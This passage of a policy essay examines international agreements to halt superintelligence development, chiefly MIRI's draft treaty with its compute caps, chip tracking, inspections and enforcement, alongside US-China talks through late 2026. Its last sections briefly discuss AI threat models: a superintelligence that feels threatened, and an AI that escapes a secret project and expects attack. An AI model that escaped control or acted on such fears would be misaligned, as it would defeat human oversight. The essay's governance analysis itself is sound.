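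Most of these agreements did not require general trust between states. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty during the Vietnam War, and the Montreal Protocol while they still had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Better relations do seem to have helped with chemical weapons, since those negotiations dragged on for years and finished only after the Cold War ended. But friendly relations are not enough, since the United States, Canada and Western Europe were close allies and still could not hold the Kyoto Protocol together.

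Distrust did the most damage when countries could not check what others were doing. Soviet officials did not believe that the United States had decided to disarm, although it had. By contrast, China's neighbours did not have to take its word about CFCs, because scientists could measure them in the air.

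## Whether states could agree on AI, and check compliance, in time

Nobody can detect AI training by sampling the air, so rivals who agreed to hold back would need other ways to check on each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how this could work. The paper, by researchers at MIRI, includes a full draft agreement with fifteen articles.

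### A draft led by the United States and China

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which would need both countries' consent for every decision. A technical body under the council would track chips and update the rules. Other countries could join later, and the council could admit some of them as members. This would give the two powers much more control than the draft treaty by Yudkowsky and Soares, which would give nobody a veto.

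Scher and colleagues think a halt would need both the United States and China. If the United States stopped alone, they expect a Chinese company to catch up in about six months. If both stopped but let other countries continue, one of those might catch up in a couple of years.

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication.

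| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, and developers may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The ban starts at less training compute than the leading models of 2025 used. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. By the middle of that year, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using these models, many of which anyone can download, but could not legally train them much further. The technical body could make exceptions for applications such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

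Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they chose to limit the computation used to train it because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training.

### Hidden chips

Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared building that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Governments would have 120 days to find these groups, using sales records, electricity data, satellite images and informants, and move them into declared buildings.

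The next table shows how long different numbers of H100s would take to reach the 10²⁴ limit. The times extend Scher and colleagues' calculation for 16 chips and ignore the difficulty of making thousands of chips work together. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' rough view of how hard the chips would be to find.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding them |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult |
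| 100 | 4 months | Probably difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably feasible |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |

A government that hid 1,000 chips could therefore pass the limit in less than two weeks. With 10,000 chips, it could reach 100 times the limit in four months, though other countries' spies would probably find a site that large. Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would require, or therefore how many hidden chips would be too many.

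New chips are easier to track than old ones. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML makes. Taiwan's disputed status complicates a treaty that China would help to run. But Taiwan already allows international inspections of its nuclear sites without belonging to the NPT, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

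China may not depend on those factories forever. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they could still buy, because China was trying to build its own supply chain. He thought China was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). American export controls give China a strong reason to continue, and foreign inspectors would find it harder to track chips from a separate Chinese industry.

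Inspectors would also have to find out whether the declared chips were running an old model or training a new one, which for now would require continuing physical access. Future chips might report their own use securely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers, of the Center for a New American Security, that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could withstand tampering by a government afraid of getting caught. Weaker versions might take only months. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress.

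In RAND's *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) were cautiously optimistic about checking compliance. They identified six largely independent ways to do it, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them and programmes for whistleblowers, so anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. But nobody had yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices, so the report is better evidence that verification is possible than that it is ready to use.

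The draft's own rules could also hinder verification. The Executive Council must approve short-notice inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could block action over biological weapons. The other country would then have to rely on its spies, whose work the draft protects from interference.

### Better methods and secret research

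Even if inspectors found every chip, a limit on computation would gradually stop working, because the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by about two thirds a year. If this continued, inspectors who started by monitoring groups of 16 chips would have to monitor groups of about five after one year and single chips after three to maintain the same level of safety. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary people's computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

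Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required about sevenfold, as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress.

The draft would therefore also restrict research on methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on more efficient AI chips, and on ways to spread training across many sites. Scher and colleagues call such a ban "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They think it is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview these people and protect those who report violations. Inspectors would also read the code for medium-sized training runs, and an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

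Limits on AI research would be much harder to verify than the limits on chips. A few people can test an idea on a small number of computers, and a government that wanted to cheat could keep its researchers away from interviewers. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons agency, kept most of its work hidden for years, and it employed far more people than a secret AI project might need.

Tracking human researchers may soon be a poor way to tell who is doing research, because AI could do the work instead. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The draft would allow existing models to keep running, so a government could set thousands of copies to work on better training methods inside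 a declared data centre, with hardly anyone involved who might expose it.

Scher and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. They wrote that once a model could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would require more intrusive inspections. They considered their draft technically sufficient for late 2025 but warned that later advances could weaken it. METR's results suggest that the draft may already need these stricter controls.

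### Leaving the agreement

A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice, and would have to cooperate while the others made sure it could not build a superintelligence. A government in a hurry might ignore these rules. If it took back a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could train a model with 100 times the permitted computation in about 12 days. Members would have five days just to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation.

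Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would give everyone more warning, since rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would also take away the benefits of existing AI.

The agreement would rely on the threat of punishment. Members could impose sanctions, deny visas or go to the UN Security Council. In an emergency, or if all else failed, they could launch a cyberattack or a limited military strike on the offending project, but they would have to explain their reasons publicly and stop once the project stopped. The agreement would therefore keep some of the danger of deterrence by sabotage. Inspections should make attacks on harmless projects less likely, but a strike on an American or Chinese data centre could still start a war.

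### Asking for less

The temporary halt that Bostrom suggested in 2026 would be easier to verify.

| | MIRI's draft | Bostrom's temporary halt |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Large training runs and some research | Large training runs |
| What inspectors check | All sizeable groups of chips, medium-sized training runs and research | Whether the biggest data centres are idle |
| Who takes part | Eventually almost every country | The United States and China |
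| How long it lasts | Until superintelligence is safe to build, perhaps decades | A fixed period |

An idle data centre uses much less electricity and gives off much less heat than a busy one, so inspectors could do most of this work without seeing any company's secrets. But idle data centres can't serve customers. If governments let data centres keep serving them, inspectors would again have to work out what the chips were doing.

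Research would continue during a temporary halt. After a year of progress at the recent rate, the same chips would be about three times as effective, so development might jump when the halt ended. Safety researchers would also have a year to study models that no longer changed every few months. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but do not think anyone can count on solving alignment in that time.

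They do not expect governments to adopt their full draft at once either. MIRI describes a gradual path:

1. The United States and China promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each starts tracking its own chips and research, and they share a limited amount of information.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, tell each other about their most dangerous systems, and give notice of major training runs.
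3. They negotiate limits and test inspection methods together, then turn the result into an agreement that other countries can join.

The early steps are useful even if the later ones never happen. Countries that had tracked their chips for a few years could also introduce a cap much faster in a crisis.

### What governments had done by December 2026

Governments have agreed at the United Nations to study and discuss AI. In a preliminary report published on 1 July 2026, a panel of 40 independent experts warned that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing abilities. The panel also said that governments need evidence to make good rules, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (United Nations, 2026).

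António Guterres told governments, "do not wait" (UN News (2026)). But the panel's job is scientific and it cannot regulate, as UN India's *AI explained* points out. The UN arranged for governments to hear the panel's findings on 6 and 7 July in Geneva, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a discussion forum that cannot impose rules. The panel's first full report is due in 2027.

The international AI summits have not produced binding limits either. At the first, in Britain in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration from the Paris summit in 2025. Britain had called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, but France chose "AI Action Summit"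 and India, which hosted the next summit in February 2026, chose "AI Impact Summit". The names reflect how far attention had moved from danger to economic benefits.

Talks between the United States and China have been more active. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May, September and November 2026, and they expect to meet again in December (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The September meeting produced the AI dialogue and the planned incident channel. Bessent said in November that the two countries also expected to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (quoted in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

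As of mid-November, public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

After the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that both leaders had agreed that humans would be involved in any major military operation that uses AI. This seems to go further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent described no way to check compliance. Checking would be hard because an officer who approves hundreds of targets an hour on a computer's advice is involved in each decision, though perhaps not very meaningfully.

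These arrangements resemble parts of MIRI's first two steps. The countries have agreed to a channel and some exchange of information, but have not publicly agreed to report their chips or give notice of training runs. On the day they met in Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

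### What pulls against an agreement

The American government often describes AI as a contest to win, and titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September 2026, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent called a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using for cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad (AsiaOne).

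Washington also accuses Chinese companies of copying American models. In a White House memo, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In September three US security agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The agencies objected to distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Chinese officials had reportedly defended the practice in July as a standard technique (Reuters, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*).

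The accusations make it harder for American leaders to trust a Chinese promise or to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Distillation is also a technical problem for a capability cap, because a developer can use it to gain some of a stronger model's abilities with much less computation. A country might therefore stay under the limit on training and still make rapid progress.

American competition law may discourage companies from slowing down together while they wait for governments. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust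 exemption so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought safety work did not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome official guidance.

The lawsuit could make executives more wary of a voluntary slowdown even if it fails. It is a much smaller obstacle to a treaty, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring with one another. Fear of lawsuits might lead companies to ask for binding rules instead.

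### How fast treaties and AI move

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete half the time. A task's length is the time it takes skilled people. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. By November 2026 it had reached 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and METR estimated that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year.

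The table shows how many doublings would fit between the first formal talks on each earlier agreement and the date it came into force.

| Agreement | Months of talks | Months from signing to taking effect | Doublings in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Montreal Protocol | 9 | 16 | 7 |
| SALT I | 30 | 4 | 10 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 57 | 2 | 16 |
| START | 109 | 40 | 41 |

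Even the fastest of these would leave time for six doublings in the length of task that models can complete. If the trend continued, models would go from tasks that take a person 27 hours to tasks that take more than 1,700, or about ten months of full-time work. Over the 12 years that START took, the same calculation gives numbers too large to be meaningful. A trend this steep might not last, and skill at software doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous. But after two years of talks, negotiators would be regulating very different systems from those that existed when they began.

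The limits might also be out of date by the time they took effect. If training became three times as efficient each year, then in two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that would take 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train today. Scher and colleagues would therefore let the head of the technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Nuclear treaties rarely needed such a rule, because missile silos do not become more powerful that quickly.

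Governments can move faster when leaders want an agreement and have settled the hardest question. Once negotiators had decided to leave out underground tests, the talks that finally produced the test ban in July 1963 took less than two weeks. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft so that governments would have something to work from if an alarming incident suddenly changed their minds.

An incident could not supply the missing technology, however. If secure chips took at least two years to develop, a quick agreement would have to rely on human inspectors. It could still cover the largest data centres almost immediately, since intelligence agencies probably know where most of them are. Smaller ones could be added later. A rough agreement that took effect in months might therefore reduce the danger more than a thorough one that took years, provided members kept improving it.

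### Whether a narrow agreement would be enough

Hostile states could address most of the concern about an AI race with a narrow agreement not to build superintelligence, if it covered every country able to build it. Developers would no longer have to cut corners to finish first, and states could rely on inspections instead of trusting each other to comply.

Imperfect verification could still deter cheating. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 12 if it races alone and 1 if both race. Suppose that when a state is caught cheating, the other side starts racing too, so the cheat gets 1 instead of 12. If the chance of getting caught is *d*, cheating is worth an average of 12(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 12 − 11*d*. Complying is better if *d* is above about 18%. But if winning alone were worth 100, *d* would have to be above about 91%. Inspectors would therefore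 have a much easier job if governments believed that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable, because they would expect to gain little from winning.

These numbers show when a state would be deterred from cheating. If one successful violation could cause a catastrophe, inspectors would also have to catch violations early enough for someone to stop them.

A narrow agreement would do less about AI built for war. Under MIRI's draft, armies could still use existing models to plan attacks or control drones, and compete to do it better. The Shenzhen understanding addresses military use but doesn't limit what either country may build.

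The threat argument sets a condition that is harder to meet. While the agreement held, no superintelligence would exist to feel threatened, so the problem would arise only after governments lifted the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, and then building superintelligence in a single project that the whole world monitors. They do not call for an end to war first.

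A shared project would remove one reason for the AI to fear attack, because the AI would not belong to a state whose enemies wanted to destroy it. Controls on chips would also make it harder for people to build the rival AI that Soares expects a superintelligence to worry about. But humans would still have armies, and their agreement would authorise attacks on any unapproved superintelligence, so an AI that escaped from a secret project would have good reason to expect an attack.

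A narrow agreement would be ambiguous evidence of what humanity wants. It would show that enemies can keep a bargain when each can check on the other, but it would also contain many precautions against cheating, which an AI could take as proof that humans still expect the worst of one another. Carayannis and Draper would therefore still want their peace treaty, while most people who worry only about the race could do without it.
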